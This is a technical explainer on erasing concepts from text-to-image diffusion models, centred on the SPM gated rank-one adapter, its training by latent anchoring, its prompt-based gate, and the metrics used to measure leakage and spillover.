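# Gated adapters for concept erasure in image generators

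## How a concept is removed from an image generator and how side effects are measured

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model so that it stops drawing one chosen thing, called the target concept, such as a cartoon character, a living artist's style, a celebrity's face, or nudity. A gated adapter does this with two added parts. The adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a layer's output while the original weights stay fixed. The gate is a rule that sets how strongly the adapter acts, based on the prompt or the model's internal features.

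Before erasure, developers could filter the training data and retrain the model, or screen finished images, but both methods work poorly. Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly released model, and training its version 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested version 2.0 on 4,703 risky prompts and still found 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Screening finished images takes far less computation, but anyone who has the code can delete the filter.

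### From words to a picture

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step a neural network takes the noisy image, the step number and a representation of the prompt, and predicts the noise. The sampler subtracts some of that noise and repeats, often 20 to 50 times. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a design in which all this happens on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

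The prompt enters through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Those vectors reach the image in the cross-attention layers:

Q = W_Q · image features,  K = W_K · text vectors,  V = W_V · text vectors

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each location in the forming image produces a query (a row of Q), and each token produces a key of length d and a value (rows of K and V). The better a query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to that location. For example, a location that is turning into a dog's ear draws mostly on the token "dog". Most erasure methods work on W_K and W_V because every token passes through them.

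The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so a concept also leaves traces in the tokens of the words around it. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. Not everything in a picture comes from the text, either. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found that the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contribute the features of a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car".

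Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out in *Haste Makes Waste?* that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion. Results from those versions may not carry over to newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which use transformer networks with a different training objective.

### Training against a concept

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further towards a new goal. ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, takes the goal from the model itself. A frozen copy predicts the noise in the same half-formed image twice, once with the target's name c and once with an empty prompt. The difference is the direction in which the name pulls the picture, and training pushes the edited model the other way:

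new prediction for c = ε(x, t) − η · [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here ε is the frozen copy's prediction, x is the noisy image, t is the step and η is the strength of the push. This goal doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. When Lu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities with ESD, fewer of the resulting images contained any face.

Four other ungated methods serve as standard comparisons:

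- Concept Ablation, from Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the model to treat "Grumpy Cat" as it treats "cat". "Cat" is then the replacement concept. (Kumari and colleagues call it the anchor, a word that other work reserves for concepts to keep.)
- Selective Amnesia, from Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, retrains the target's name on images of a replacement, penalises changes to weights that matter for other content, and replays samples of what should stay.
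- UCE, from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, skips training and solves an equation for new W_K and W_V that send the target to its replacement and hold a list of other concepts in place.
- MACE trains a separate adapter for each target, then fuses them all into one set of cross-attention weights.

### Why the damage spreads and grows

All five methods produce a single set of weights that is used for every prompt. If an edit adds Δ to a weight matrix W, the output for any text vector c changes by Δc, even if c is unrelated to the target. The simplest edit has the form Δ = αβᵀ, which changes the output by (β·c)α, so the more c overlaps with β, the further its output shifts along α. The text vector for "Minnie" overlaps a good deal with the one for "Mickey". A neighbour concept is a concept to keep that resembles the target in this way.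 Spillover is the unwanted change in images of a neighbour or any other kept concept. UCE protects the concepts on its list, but the list can't include every concept worth keeping.

Side effects also depend on which weights are changed. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by tuning only the cross-attention layers, the effect was mostly limited to prompts that name Van Gogh. Tuning the other layers instead also removed aspects of the style from images generated in many other artists' styles.

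With many targets the disturbances add up, and faster than one might expect. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, write out the squared size of the total shift that N edits cause in an unrelated prompt:

‖Σᵢ Δᵢc‖² = Σᵢ ‖Δᵢc‖² + Σ_{i≠j} (Δᵢc)·(Δⱼc)

The first sum has N terms and the second has N(N−1), so ten edits give 90 cross terms and a hundred give 9,900. Cross terms can cancel if the edits push in unrelated directions, but Wu and colleagues find that they often don't, because edits that share a replacement such as "a person" all respond to prompts that resemble it, and because the output directions of successive edits overlap.

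The decline is clear for celebrities. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a face detector recognised 100 celebrities whom the model was supposed to keep. The unedited model scored 89.66%. The score fell to 71.19% after UCE erased 10 other celebrities, 31.94% after 50, and 20.92% after 100. The UCE paper reports less damage, with general image quality staying close to the original up to 100 erased artists and collapsing at 500. Its test protected all the remaining artists out of 1,000, so at 100 erasures it protected 900, which probably explains much of the difference.

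A gate isn't strictly necessary, because careful edits to shared weights can preserve much of what the model should keep. SPEED, the method of Li and colleagues, restricts its edit to directions that leave the kept concepts almost untouched, and it retains 85.54% accuracy after 100 erasures. Wu and colleagues set a harder task, erasing 100 celebrities one after another. On retention, SPEED scored 54.4%, UCE scored zero and their own method scored 65.9%, compared with 70.6% for the unedited model. With their method, the detector still recognised 3.5% of the erased faces. Gating instead leaves the weights alone unless the target seems to be present.

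### Adapters and gates

Most of the adapters in question are low-rank adapters, often called LoRA. For a layer that computes y = Wx, the adapter adds a second path:

y = Wx + BAx

If x has n entries and y has m, then A is an r × n matrix and B is m × r, with r much smaller than n and m. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. Training changes only A and B. For a layer with 768 inputs and 320 outputs, W has 245,760 weights, while an adapter of rank 4 has 4,352.

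On its own this solves nothing, since BA is just another Δ. Anyone can add it to W once and for all, and then it disturbs unrelated prompts like any other edit. But as long as it stays separate, a gate can scale it:

y = Wx + g(input) · BAx

The gate value g runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). At 0, the layer computes exactly what it did before the adapter was added. With several targets, each has its own adapter and gate, and the layer adds up the scaled contributions. If a model has 100 adapters and only one gate is open while the other 99 are at zero, only one edit is applied to the prompt and all 9,900 cross terms between adapters are zero.

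The outcome then depends on the gate, which can fail in two ways. In a false opening, the gate opens although the prompt doesn't ask for the target, and the adapter suppresses something in an unrelated image, which is called spillover. In a missed opening, the gate stays closed or nearly closed although the prompt asks for the target, and the original model draws it at full quality. The result is leakage, which means the target still appears after erasure. Developers often balance these two errors with anchor concepts, which are concepts to keep that are used to train the adapter or set the gate's threshold. A stricter threshold causes fewer false openings but more missed ones.

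Telling whether the gate or the adapter failed requires the gate values as well as the images. The erased concept can still appear when the gate is fully open if the adapter is too weak, and a gate that opens by mistake does little harm if the adapter barely affects that prompt.

Gates also differ in what they read.

A gate can compare **the whole prompt** with the target's name and compute one value before generation starts. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this in its system, SPM. This method takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it can't limit the adapter to one part of the image. If the target is Snoopy, a prompt for Snoopy beside a lighthouse opens the gate for the lighthouse too.

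When gating applies to **single text tokens**, each token gets its own g, so the adapter can act on "Snoopy" and leave "lighthouse" alone. The obvious difficulty is that a concept leaves traces in the surrounding words, as in the puppy experiment.

A gate that reads **features of the image being generated** can open for one region and stay closed for the rest, and in principle it can detect a target that the prompt never names. But it has to work from a partly formed image. Lu and colleagues note that portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley both begin as a vague outline that could be anyone. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that GLoCE, which reads image features, still degrades neighbour concepts.

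Unlike a permanent edit, a gate has to run beside the model, so anyone who has the files can remove it. For this reason, Li and colleagues call external modules fragile in open-source settings.

### Measuring erasure and spillover

Several measures use CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, where a picture and a fitting caption are close together. The **CLIP score** is the similarity between an image and a text. After erasure, the score should be low for the target's name and high for kept concepts. Papers scale the score differently, so it can be compared only within one paper. For Snoopy images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Lyu and colleagues report 74.43 and Li and colleagues report 28.51.

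The **CLIP error rate** uses CLIP as a two-way classifier between the target and the replacement, and measures the share of target prompts whose images are classified as the replacement. A higher rate means more thorough erasure. In Lyu and colleagues' test on Snoopy, the rate was 0.62% for the unedited model, 5.50% for Concept Ablation and 77.62% for ESD.

**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a feature vector, and FID is the distance between the two clouds of vectors, counting both their means and their spread. Lower is closer. It comes in two versions that answer different questions:

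- *FID against the original model's images* takes one kept concept and compares pictures from before and after erasure. It measures change, so a picture that is different but equally good still counts against the method.
- *FID on COCO captions* uses everyday captions from the COCO dataset and compares the results with real photographs. It measures general quality.

COCO FID can miss severe local damage. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with ESD, it rose only from 13.24 to 13.68, but for Mickey, whom the model was supposed to keep, FID against the original images was 129.07. Pikachu's FID rose from 72.18 with one character erased to 137.23 with three, while COCO FID was still 13.46. Both Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use COCO captions but compare with the original model's images, so their "COCO FID" of about 40 isn't comparable with these COCO scores. FID also doesn't measure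 whether a picture fits its prompt, which is partly why Ziv and Sharif prefer a score trained on human preferences.

**Classifier accuracy** is a more direct measure, based on whether a recogniser can still find the concept. Lu and colleagues erase one of ten object classes at a time and have CLIP classify 200 images per class. Accuracy should fall on the target and stay high on kept concepts. They also measure accuracy on synonyms, which should fall too, because a method that blocks only the exact word is easy to get around. With "airplane" erased, UCE leaves 40.32% accuracy on the word itself and 49.83% on its synonyms. For celebrities they use a face detector instead of CLIP, and for nudity they use a detector that counts exposed body parts.

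A single ranking needs a single number, and the usual choice is the **harmonic mean**. For celebrities it combines two rates:

H = 2 / [1/(1 − accuracy on targets) + 1/(accuracy on kept concepts)]

The object test adds a third term for synonyms, 1/(1 − accuracy on synonyms), and puts 3 on top.

The harmonic mean gives a low score to a model that preserves other concepts but barely erases the target. In Li and colleagues' test with 10 target celebrities, the unedited model has 91.99% accuracy on the targets and 89.66% on the kept faces, so its erasure rate is 0.0801 and its preservation rate is 0.8966. The ordinary average of these rates is 48.8%, but the harmonic mean is 2 / (12.48 + 1.12) = 14.7%, because the small erasure rate has a large reciprocal, which makes up most of the sum. Concept Ablation also scores low in Lu and colleagues' object test, where its accuracy is 98.56% on the kept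 classes and 98.34% on the target, and its harmonic mean is 3.63%.

The harmonic mean also falls when a method erases its targets but damages other concepts. UCE with 100 celebrities erases every target but keeps only 20.92% of the others, so it scores 34.60%. A middling harmonic mean can therefore come from leakage or from spillover, and readers need the separate accuracies to tell which.

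## The one-dimensional membrane adapter and its training by latent anchoring

SPM (concept-SemiPermeable Membrane) is a rank-1 adapter, the smallest that the low-rank formula allows. It is named for its aim of blocking one concept while letting all others through. Lyu and colleagues published it at CVPR 2024 and tested it on Stable Diffusion, mostly version 1.4, so its scores below come from that generation of models.

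### Two vectors in each layer

Where the original layer computes y = Wx, a layer with an SPM computes

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

The input x has n entries and the output y has m. The regulator v_reg also has n entries, and its dot product with x is a single number. That number multiplies the erasing signal v_sig, which has m entries, and the layer adds the result to its output. In the notation y = Wx + BAx, A is v_reg written as a row and B is v_sig written as a column. A layer with 768 inputs and 320 outputs needs 1,088 extra numbers. Lyu and colleagues put a separate pair of vectors into the linear and convolution layers of the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise. Together, the pairs add about 0.05% to the model's size.

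The erasing signal sets the direction of the change, which is the same for every input. The regulator sets its size. Take a made-up layer with three inputs and three outputs, where the target is Mickey and W leaves its input as it is (Wx = x). Let v_reg = (0.4, 0.2, 0) and v_sig = (−2, −1, 1). If the vector for Mickey is (2, 1, 0), then

v_reg · x = 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

y = (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (−2, −1, 1) = (0, 0, 1)

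The same two vectors treat other inputs differently:

| Input | x | v_reg · x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Minnie | (2, 0, 1) | 0.8 | (0.4, −0.8, 1.8) |
| Lighthouse | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 2) |

Even before a gate is added, the adapter erases Mickey's first two entries and leaves the lighthouse unchanged. It also acts on Minnie, whose first entry is large like Mickey's, at 80% of full strength.

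This built-in response is a poor substitute for a gate value because v_reg · x is unbounded and can be negative. It doubles when x doubles, and for the input (−2, −1, 0) it is −1, so the layer adds the pattern it was supposed to remove. It also has no threshold, so every input that isn't exactly perpendicular to v_reg gets some of the erasing signal. The SPM formula is the simple edit αβᵀ from the discussion of spillover, with v_sig as α and v_reg as β.

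Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, worked out how far a linear edit of this kind can spare other concepts. They model the text vectors of kept concepts as clusters, each with a mean μ and a variance σ² in every direction. For one cluster and one SPM layer, their formula for the expected squared change in the output reduces to

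‖v_sig‖² × [(v_reg · μ)² + σ²‖v_reg‖²]

Training can remove the μ term by making v_reg perpendicular to μ. The σ² term doesn't depend on the direction of v_reg, so it shrinks only if one of the two vectors gets shorter, which also weakens the push on the target. Lee and colleagues conclude that the adapter needs a nonlinear gate. Their proof covers the cross-attention layers, where x is a text vector. SPM is also used in layers where x describes one location in the image being generated, so the regulator's output there depends on the image as well as the prompt. But each SPM is still linear in its input, so the same trade-off applies in each layer.

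### The erasing loss

Before training, v_sig is zero and v_reg holds small random numbers, so the adapter outputs zero and the model starts out unchanged. The vectors can't both start at zero, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor, and neither would change during training.

Training then minimises an erasing loss. With c for the target, s for the replacement concept, x for the noisy image and t for the step, it is

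L_era = average of ‖ε_SPM(x, c, t) − ε(x, s, t) + η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, s, t)]‖²

- ε_SPM(x, c, t) is the noise that the model predicts for the target's name with the adapter switched on. Nothing else in the formula changes during training.
- ε(x, s, t) is the original model's prediction for the replacement concept. Subtracting it pulls the adapted prediction towards the replacement.
- η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, s, t)] is the difference that naming the target makes in the original model, multiplied by the strength η. This term moves the goal past the replacement, to the side away from the target.

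The loss reaches zero when

ε_SPM(x, c, t) = ε(x, s, t) − η[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, s, t)]

Suppose that for one entry of the prediction the original model gives 5 for the target and 3 for the replacement. With η = 0 the goal is 3, the same as the replacement. With η = 1 it is 3 − 2 = 1, and with η = 10 it is 3 − 20 = −17. The original predictions come from the same network with the adapter switched off, so training needs no second copy of the model.

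The default replacement is the empty prompt. With this default, SPM has the same goal as ESD, from Gandikota and colleagues, but trains only the added vectors. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the ESD loss in full.

The goal also has a reading in terms of probability, which Lee and colleagues set out for ESD. An ideal model trained this way would draw an image with a probability proportional to

p(image) / p(target | image)^η

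If two images are equally common in the original model but one is twice as likely as the other to count as the target, the likelier one becomes half as common as the other with η = 1 and an eighth as common with η = 3.

Lyu and colleagues chose the empty prompt so that developers don't have to pick a replacement for every target, which is hard when the target is a style or nudity. SPM can also use named replacements. In the paper's sample images, Wonder Woman becomes Gal Gadot, Luke Skywalker becomes Darth Vader, and the Joker becomes either Heath Ledger or Batman.

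The empty prompt is convenient, but it probably makes spillover worse. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased concepts one at a time and used an image classifier to check 500 pictures of each of 25 concepts, in five groups such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. In each group they tried seven replacements for one target. A synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but it also erased the target least. Replacing "English springer" with another breed, the Clumber spaniel, preserved other concepts well. The empty prompt damaged them more, about as much as an unrelated concept did.

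In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on ten targets, changing only the replacement. Distant replacements suppressed the target strongly but did the most damage elsewhere. Replacements from the same category that excluded the target's defining features gave the best balance. Both teams edited shared weights, so their results don't measure SPM's own losses. But SPM's erasing loss redirects the target in the same way, so a related replacement would be worth testing wherever an obvious one exists.

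### Leaving every other concept as it was

The erasing loss puts no limit on what happens to other prompts. Ideally, training would also minimise

average over every concept c of ‖ε_SPM(x, c, t) − ε(x, c, t)‖²

This is the change that the adapter causes in the prediction for c, averaged over everything a prompt could express. According to Lyu and colleagues, nobody can use it directly, because the space of possible text encodings is far too large to average over and because that space includes the target itself, where the ideal requires no change but the erasing loss requires a large one.

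Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia handle the size of the space by collecting prompts, generating images from them and retraining the model on the pairs. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, Concept Ablation used 200 prompts and 1,000 images for each replacement. Selective Amnesia also replayed images from 5,000 general prompts, and generating its images took more than 80 GPU-hours. Lyu and colleagues object that a few thousand prompts cover only a small and possibly biased part of what the model can generate, so retraining on them distorts the rest.

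Their alternative, latent anchoring, skips both the prompts and the images. It draws text encodings straight from the continuous space in which the text encoder represents prompts, so a draw need not correspond to any phrase. The chance of drawing an encoding c falls as it gets closer to the target:

P(c) ∝ (1 − |cos(c, target)|)^α

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. The exponent α sets how strongly the rule avoids the target's surroundings. The anchoring loss L_anc is then the ideal objective with the average taken over these draws, and the total is

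L = L_era + λ L_anc

where λ is the weight given to preservation.

Lyu and colleagues report that, measured against "Mickey Mouse", the cosine is 0.98 for "Mickey" and 0.89 for "Mouse". Adding an invented distant concept with a cosine of 0.20 gives these weights:

| Encoding | Cosine to target | Weight, α = 1 | Relative to "Mickey" | Weight, α = 2 | Relative to "Mickey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
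| "Mickey" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| "Mouse" | 0.89 | 0.11 | 5.5 | 0.0121 | 30 |
| Distant concept | 0.20 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.64 | 1,600 |

At the default α = 1, the probability of sampling the distant encoding is 40 times that of "Mickey" and about 7 times that of "Mouse". At α = 0, all three are equally likely.

These ratios compare single encodings, but the number of encodings at each distance also matters. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If the candidates came evenly from all directions, almost every draw would be unrelated to the target, whatever the value of α. Actual names lie much closer together, with cosines to "Batman" of 0.82 for "Spiderman", 0.83 for "Ironman" and 0.89 for "Superman".

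### Who is left unprotected

Near neighbours of the erased concept get the least anchoring. This is deliberate for synonyms, because someone who erases "Mickey Mouse" wants "Mickey" to disappear too, and an anchor on "Mickey" would work against that. In sample images from Lyu and colleagues, "Mickey" disappears while "Mouse" largely survives, and the SPM for Batman leaves the other three superheroes largely intact. They also fed the model encodings that match no particular words but have cosines of 0.7 to 0.99 to Snoopy. For these encodings, the Snoopy adapter removed both the character and broader visual patterns associated with it.

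But cosine similarity doesn't distinguish synonyms, which should be erased, from neighbouring concepts, which should be kept, because both lie close to the target. Lyu and colleagues report Minnie as one of the Mickey adapter's failures.

The three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The cosine between Mickey (2, 1, 0) and Minnie (2, 0, 1) is 4/5 = 0.8, and between Mickey and the lighthouse it is 0. With α = 1, Minnie's weight is 0.2 and the lighthouse's is 1, so training samples the lighthouse five times as often. Suppose it only ever samples the lighthouse. The shortest regulator that gives 1 for Mickey and 0 for the lighthouse is the example's (0.4, 0.2, 0), which gives 0.8 for Minnie. If training also samples Minnie, it can find v_reg = (0, 1, 0), which gives 1 for Mickey and 0 for both of the others.

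With so few concepts, even rare draws of Minnie would eventually be enough. In a real layer, a regulator with 768 entries can be perpendicular to at most 767 independent directions, and there are far more concepts than that. Some error therefore has to remain, and training does little to keep it away from concepts that are rarely drawn.

Erasure also does most of its damage to neighbouring concepts. When Bui and colleagues erased "English springer" with the empty prompt as replacement, the classifier recognised all four of the other dog breeds less often, while most of the remaining concepts barely changed. The unedited model already drew the two exceptions, "bell cote" and "oboe", unreliably. Zhang and colleagues likewise found much more damage to close concepts than to random ones. Most of latent anchoring's draws therefore go to concepts that were at less risk. Those draws are still useful,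 because small changes across many unrelated prompts add up, but they don't help the concepts most at risk.

Lee and colleagues do the opposite in their own system, Concept Pinpoint Eraser. For each target celebrity they train on the most similar celebrities as anchor concepts, along with phrases related to the word "celebrities". They compared several choices of anchor concepts after erasing 50 celebrities, using a face detector to count how often it still recognised the erased people and 100 others:

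| Anchor concepts | Kept celebrities recognised | Erased celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similar celebrities and related phrases | 88.26% | 0.37% |
| Similar celebrities only | 87.75% | 0.63% |
| Related phrases only | 83.54% | 0.31% |
| COCO captions only | 81.56% | 0.26% |
| Unedited model | 90.86% | 91.35% |

Replacing everyday captions with similar celebrities recovers about 6 of the 9 points lost on kept faces, and leakage rises by less than half a point. That adapter has its own learned gate, so the gain may differ for SPM. The result still weakens the case for leaving neighbours out of the anchoring, at least for celebrities, where a developer can list the people to keep. Latent anchoring has the advantage of not needing such a list.

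Erasing a concept with SPM generally changes images of similar concepts more than images of distant ones. Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy and generated 800 images for each of five other concepts, ten for each of 80 prompt templates. They chose Mickey, Spongebob and Pikachu as the closest to Snoopy by cosine similarity, "dog" as the broader category and "legislator" at random. FID against the original model's images was 28.39 for Mickey, 30.75 for Spongebob, 18.61 for Pikachu, 10.11 for "dog" and 7.40 for "legislator". ESD scored at least 45.94 on all five. The SPM scores come from the complete system, including the scaling by prompt that makes it a gated adapter, so they don't isolate the effect of anchoring.

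The same pattern appeared on a finer scale when Lyu and colleagues erased a single painting, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They compared images from before and after the erasure using a copy-detection score, where higher means more alike. The erased painting scored 0.09. Two other Van Goghs, *Café Terrace at Night* and *Sunflowers*, scored 0.87 and 0.84, while a Vermeer scored 0.98 and a Monet 0.94. The other Van Goghs changed more than the works by other artists but remained recognisable, so weak anchoring near the target doesn't always ruin the concepts there.

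### Settings

Each training step takes a noisy image and computes three noise predictions for the erasing loss: one for the target with the adapter on, one for the target with it off, and one for the replacement with it off. It then draws four text encodings as anchors, predicts the noise for each with the adapter on and off, and adds up the differences. The step updates only v_reg and v_sig. Lyu and colleagues run 3,000 steps, for a total of 12,000 anchor draws per SPM, which takes about 1.2 hours per concept on one A100 graphics card. They report 0.7 hours for ESD, 0.4 for Concept Ablation including its data, and 60 for Selective Amnesia.

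They set λ to 1,000. Both losses are squared, so a shift of 0.03 in the prediction for an anchor draw then counts as much as a shortfall of 1 in the prediction for the target. They left α and η at 1 without a careful search. Nudity needed different settings, since prompts often imply it without any explicit word. For that target they trained for 15,000 steps, raised η to 3, cut λ to 100 and doubled the adapter's strength when generating images.

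### Does a wider adapter help?

A rank of 1 sounds too restrictive for something as varied as a cartoon character, so Lyu and colleagues trained adapters with 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions to erase Mickey:

| Dimensions | Mickey, CLIP score | Mickey, CLIP error rate | Snoopy, FID | "Legislator", FID | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 71.94 | 2.50% | – | – | 13.24 |
| 1 | 63.04 | 13.50% | 31.28 | 10.67 | 13.25 |
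| 2 | 61.96 | 15.25% | 32.08 | 11.94 | 13.26 |
| 4 | 62.70 | 14.88% | 31.21 | 10.69 | 13.23 |
| 8 | 62.01 | 16.62% | 32.04 | 10.99 | 13.25 |

Using eight times as many parameters changes the error rate by about 3 points and has no consistent effect on anything else. One dimension per layer is probably enough because the erasure doesn't depend on any single layer. Each layer can push in only one direction, but the direction differs across layers, and the network applies nonlinear steps between them.

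The test covers one character, and a broader target may need a higher rank. When erasing celebrities and artistic styles, Lee and colleagues also use rank 1 for the part of their adapter that changes the output, but they raise it to 4 for explicit content.

The erasure scores look weak. With a one-dimensional adapter, CLIP classifies only 13.5% of the Mickey images as the replacement. Lyu and colleagues argue that the sample images no longer show Mickey, and that pushing the CLIP score lower mainly changes other parts of the picture, such as the background. This is plausible, since their method tries to keep the rest of the scene and CLIP scores the whole image, but they offer only sample images as evidence and don't count how many still show Mickey.

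### Turning up the strength

The strength η has a clearer effect than width. Lyu and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 10 while erasing Snoopy:

| η | Snoopy, CLIP score | Snoopy, CLIP error rate | Mickey, FID | "Dog", FID | "Legislator", FID | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 74.43 | 0.62% | – | – | – | 13.24 |
| 0.5 | 57.49 | 18.13% | 27.06 | 9.76 | 6.50 | 13.24 |
| 1 | 55.48 | 20.12% | 28.39 | 10.11 | 7.40 | 13.24 |
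| 3 | 52.86 | 31.75% | 28.90 | 11.65 | 8.66 | 13.24 |
| 10 | 50.59 | 41.38% | 29.80 | 12.57 | 10.08 | 13.26 |

Across the range, the error rate more than doubles, and FID rises by roughly 3 points for both near and distant concepts. That is a 10% increase for Mickey and a 55% increase for "legislator", whose FID started much lower. COCO FID hardly changes.

Increasing η twentyfold has less effect than one might expect from such a large change in the training goal, probably because the heavy weight on anchoring limits how much the adapter changes. Scaling by prompt further limits spillover. The default of 1 looks cautious on these scores, because a value of 3 erases noticeably more and raises FID by only about one point on most of the other concepts. Even at η = 10, SPM erases Snoopy much less thoroughly than ESD does, but its FID for Mickey is less than a quarter of ESD's.

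## Scaling each adapter by how well the prompt matches its concept

Training fixes the strength η, but SPM also scales each adapter by how closely each prompt matches the adapter's concept. Lyu and colleagues call this facilitated transport, a term from biology for the way a membrane helps certain molecules across. They added it because anchoring alone doesn't stop adapters from disturbing other images when several run together.

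With k adapters installed, a layer computes

y = Wx + g₁ (v_reg,1 · x) v_sig,1 + … + g_k (v_reg,k · x) v_sig,k

Each gate value depends only on the prompt and the name of that adapter's target concept, so the same value applies in every layer, at every image location and at every denoising step. The gate has no trained parameters.

The gate multiplies the adapter's existing selectivity. In the made-up layer above, Minnie received 80% of the erasing signal meant for Mickey. With g = 0.5, that falls to 40%.

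### Similarity and shared tokens

The gate combines two measures of how well the prompt matches the target. One is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the whole prompt and of the target's name. This can be low even when the prompt names the target. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, "The swirling night sky above the village, in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", presumably because most of the sentence describes a sky and a village. With this measure alone, the adapter would run at less than half strength on an explicit request for the target.

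The other measure looks for the name itself:

token share = (tokens of the name that also occur in the prompt) / (tokens in the name)

g = max(similarity, token share)

The example prompt contains all of the name's tokens, so the token share is 1 and g = max(0.46, 1) = 1.

Because the formula takes the larger value, a high value on either measure opens the gate even when the other is low. The token share therefore corrects some missed openings, but it can't correct a false opening caused by a high similarity, and it can also cause false openings.

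### Other prompts for the same gate

Lyu and colleagues work through only that prompt. The other rows below are calculations from their formula for invented prompts, not measurements. The calculations assume that CLIP's tokenizer, which ignores capital letters, splits the name into "van" and "gogh". If it instead splits "gogh" into two pieces, the shares of 0.5 become 0.33.

| Prompt, with "Van Gogh" as the target | Token share | g |
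|---|---|---|
| The night sky in the style of Van Gogh | 1 | 1 |
| "a delivery van" | 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| "a portrait by Anthony van Dyck" | 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| "a vase of tulips, nothing like Van Gogh" | 1 | 1 |
| "a night sky by the Dutch painter who cut off his ear" | 0 | the similarity alone |

The gate opens for the delivery van prompt when it should stay closed, and its value there is higher than the one similarity alone gave to a real request for Van Gogh's style. The damage may still be small if the adapter barely responds to vans, but the gate provides at most half of the protection it should. The tulip prompt shows that the formula ignores negation.

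The gate should open for the last prompt but probably won't. Most people would recognise the painter, but the prompt shares no token with the name, so g falls back to the similarity. A similar prompt that did include the name scored only 0.46, so this one probably scores no higher.

A surname on its own causes a related problem. Lyu and colleagues' sample images for artists include one for the test prompt "A mesmerizing portrait of Debbie Harry by Warhol". If the target's name is "Andy Warhol" and each word is one token, the token share is 0.5. The prompt explicitly asks for Warhol, yet its share is the same as that of a prompt about a delivery van when the target is Van Gogh.

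Longer names tend to include common words. If the target is the painting *The Starry Night* and each word is one token, the prompt "the village at night" contains two of the name's three tokens, so g is at least 0.67. Every token has the same weight, so "the" counts as much as "starry". Giving rare tokens more weight would be a simple improvement.

One weakness of the similarity is that it depends on the prompt's form as well as its meaning. Given the cosine that Lyu and colleagues measured between the two names, a prompt consisting only of "Superman" would set the Batman gate to 0.89, almost twice the similarity of the long prompt that names Van Gogh. The targets differ, but these values suggest that no single similarity threshold would separate requests for a target concept from requests for its neighbours.

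Lyu and colleagues say the Batman adapter leaves Superman intact because of the similarity measure, which both anchoring and the gate use and which they call more accurate than token overlap. But at g = 0.89, the gate removes only 11% of the adapter's effect. If the prompt was close to the bare name, Superman was preserved mostly because of the adapter's training rather than the gate.

### The gate rarely closes completely

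The published formula has no cut-off that deactivates an adapter when the prompt has little to do with its concept, although Lyu and colleagues write that the gate does this. The gate value reaches zero only if the prompt shares no token with the concept's name and the similarity is zero or negative. For an unrelated prompt with a similarity of 0.2, the adapter still acts at a fifth of its strength.

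All of the paper's images use a fixed random seed, so the original and adapted models start from the same noise. If a gate were fully closed, the two models would produce identical images and the FID between them would be 0. With Mickey erased and both safeguards in place, the FID for "legislator" is 10.67, which suggests that the gate stays partly open.

A small gate value hardly matters for one adapter, but the effects add up across many. With 100 adapters at g = 0.2, each of the 9,900 cross terms shrinks to 4% of its full size. If none of them cancel, together they could equal as many as 396 full-strength terms. A cut-off that sets small gate values to zero would remove these terms, but it would also switch off an adapter for some prompts that describe its target without naming it.

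RamailoTech's *Description of parameters in evaluation_config.yaml*, the settings page for a third-party adaptation of SPM, lists a choice of matching rule and a separate multiplier for the adapter, but no threshold. The code could still contain a fixed threshold that users can't set.

Some people who use SPM may not be using the gate. CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, keeps its own copy of the code with the original instructions, which describe three ways to generate images: a script, a notebook, and a web interface that loads the adapter as an ordinary LoRA. The gate is off in the notebook and the web interface, and the instructions warn that other concepts change more as a result, but they give no such warning for the script.

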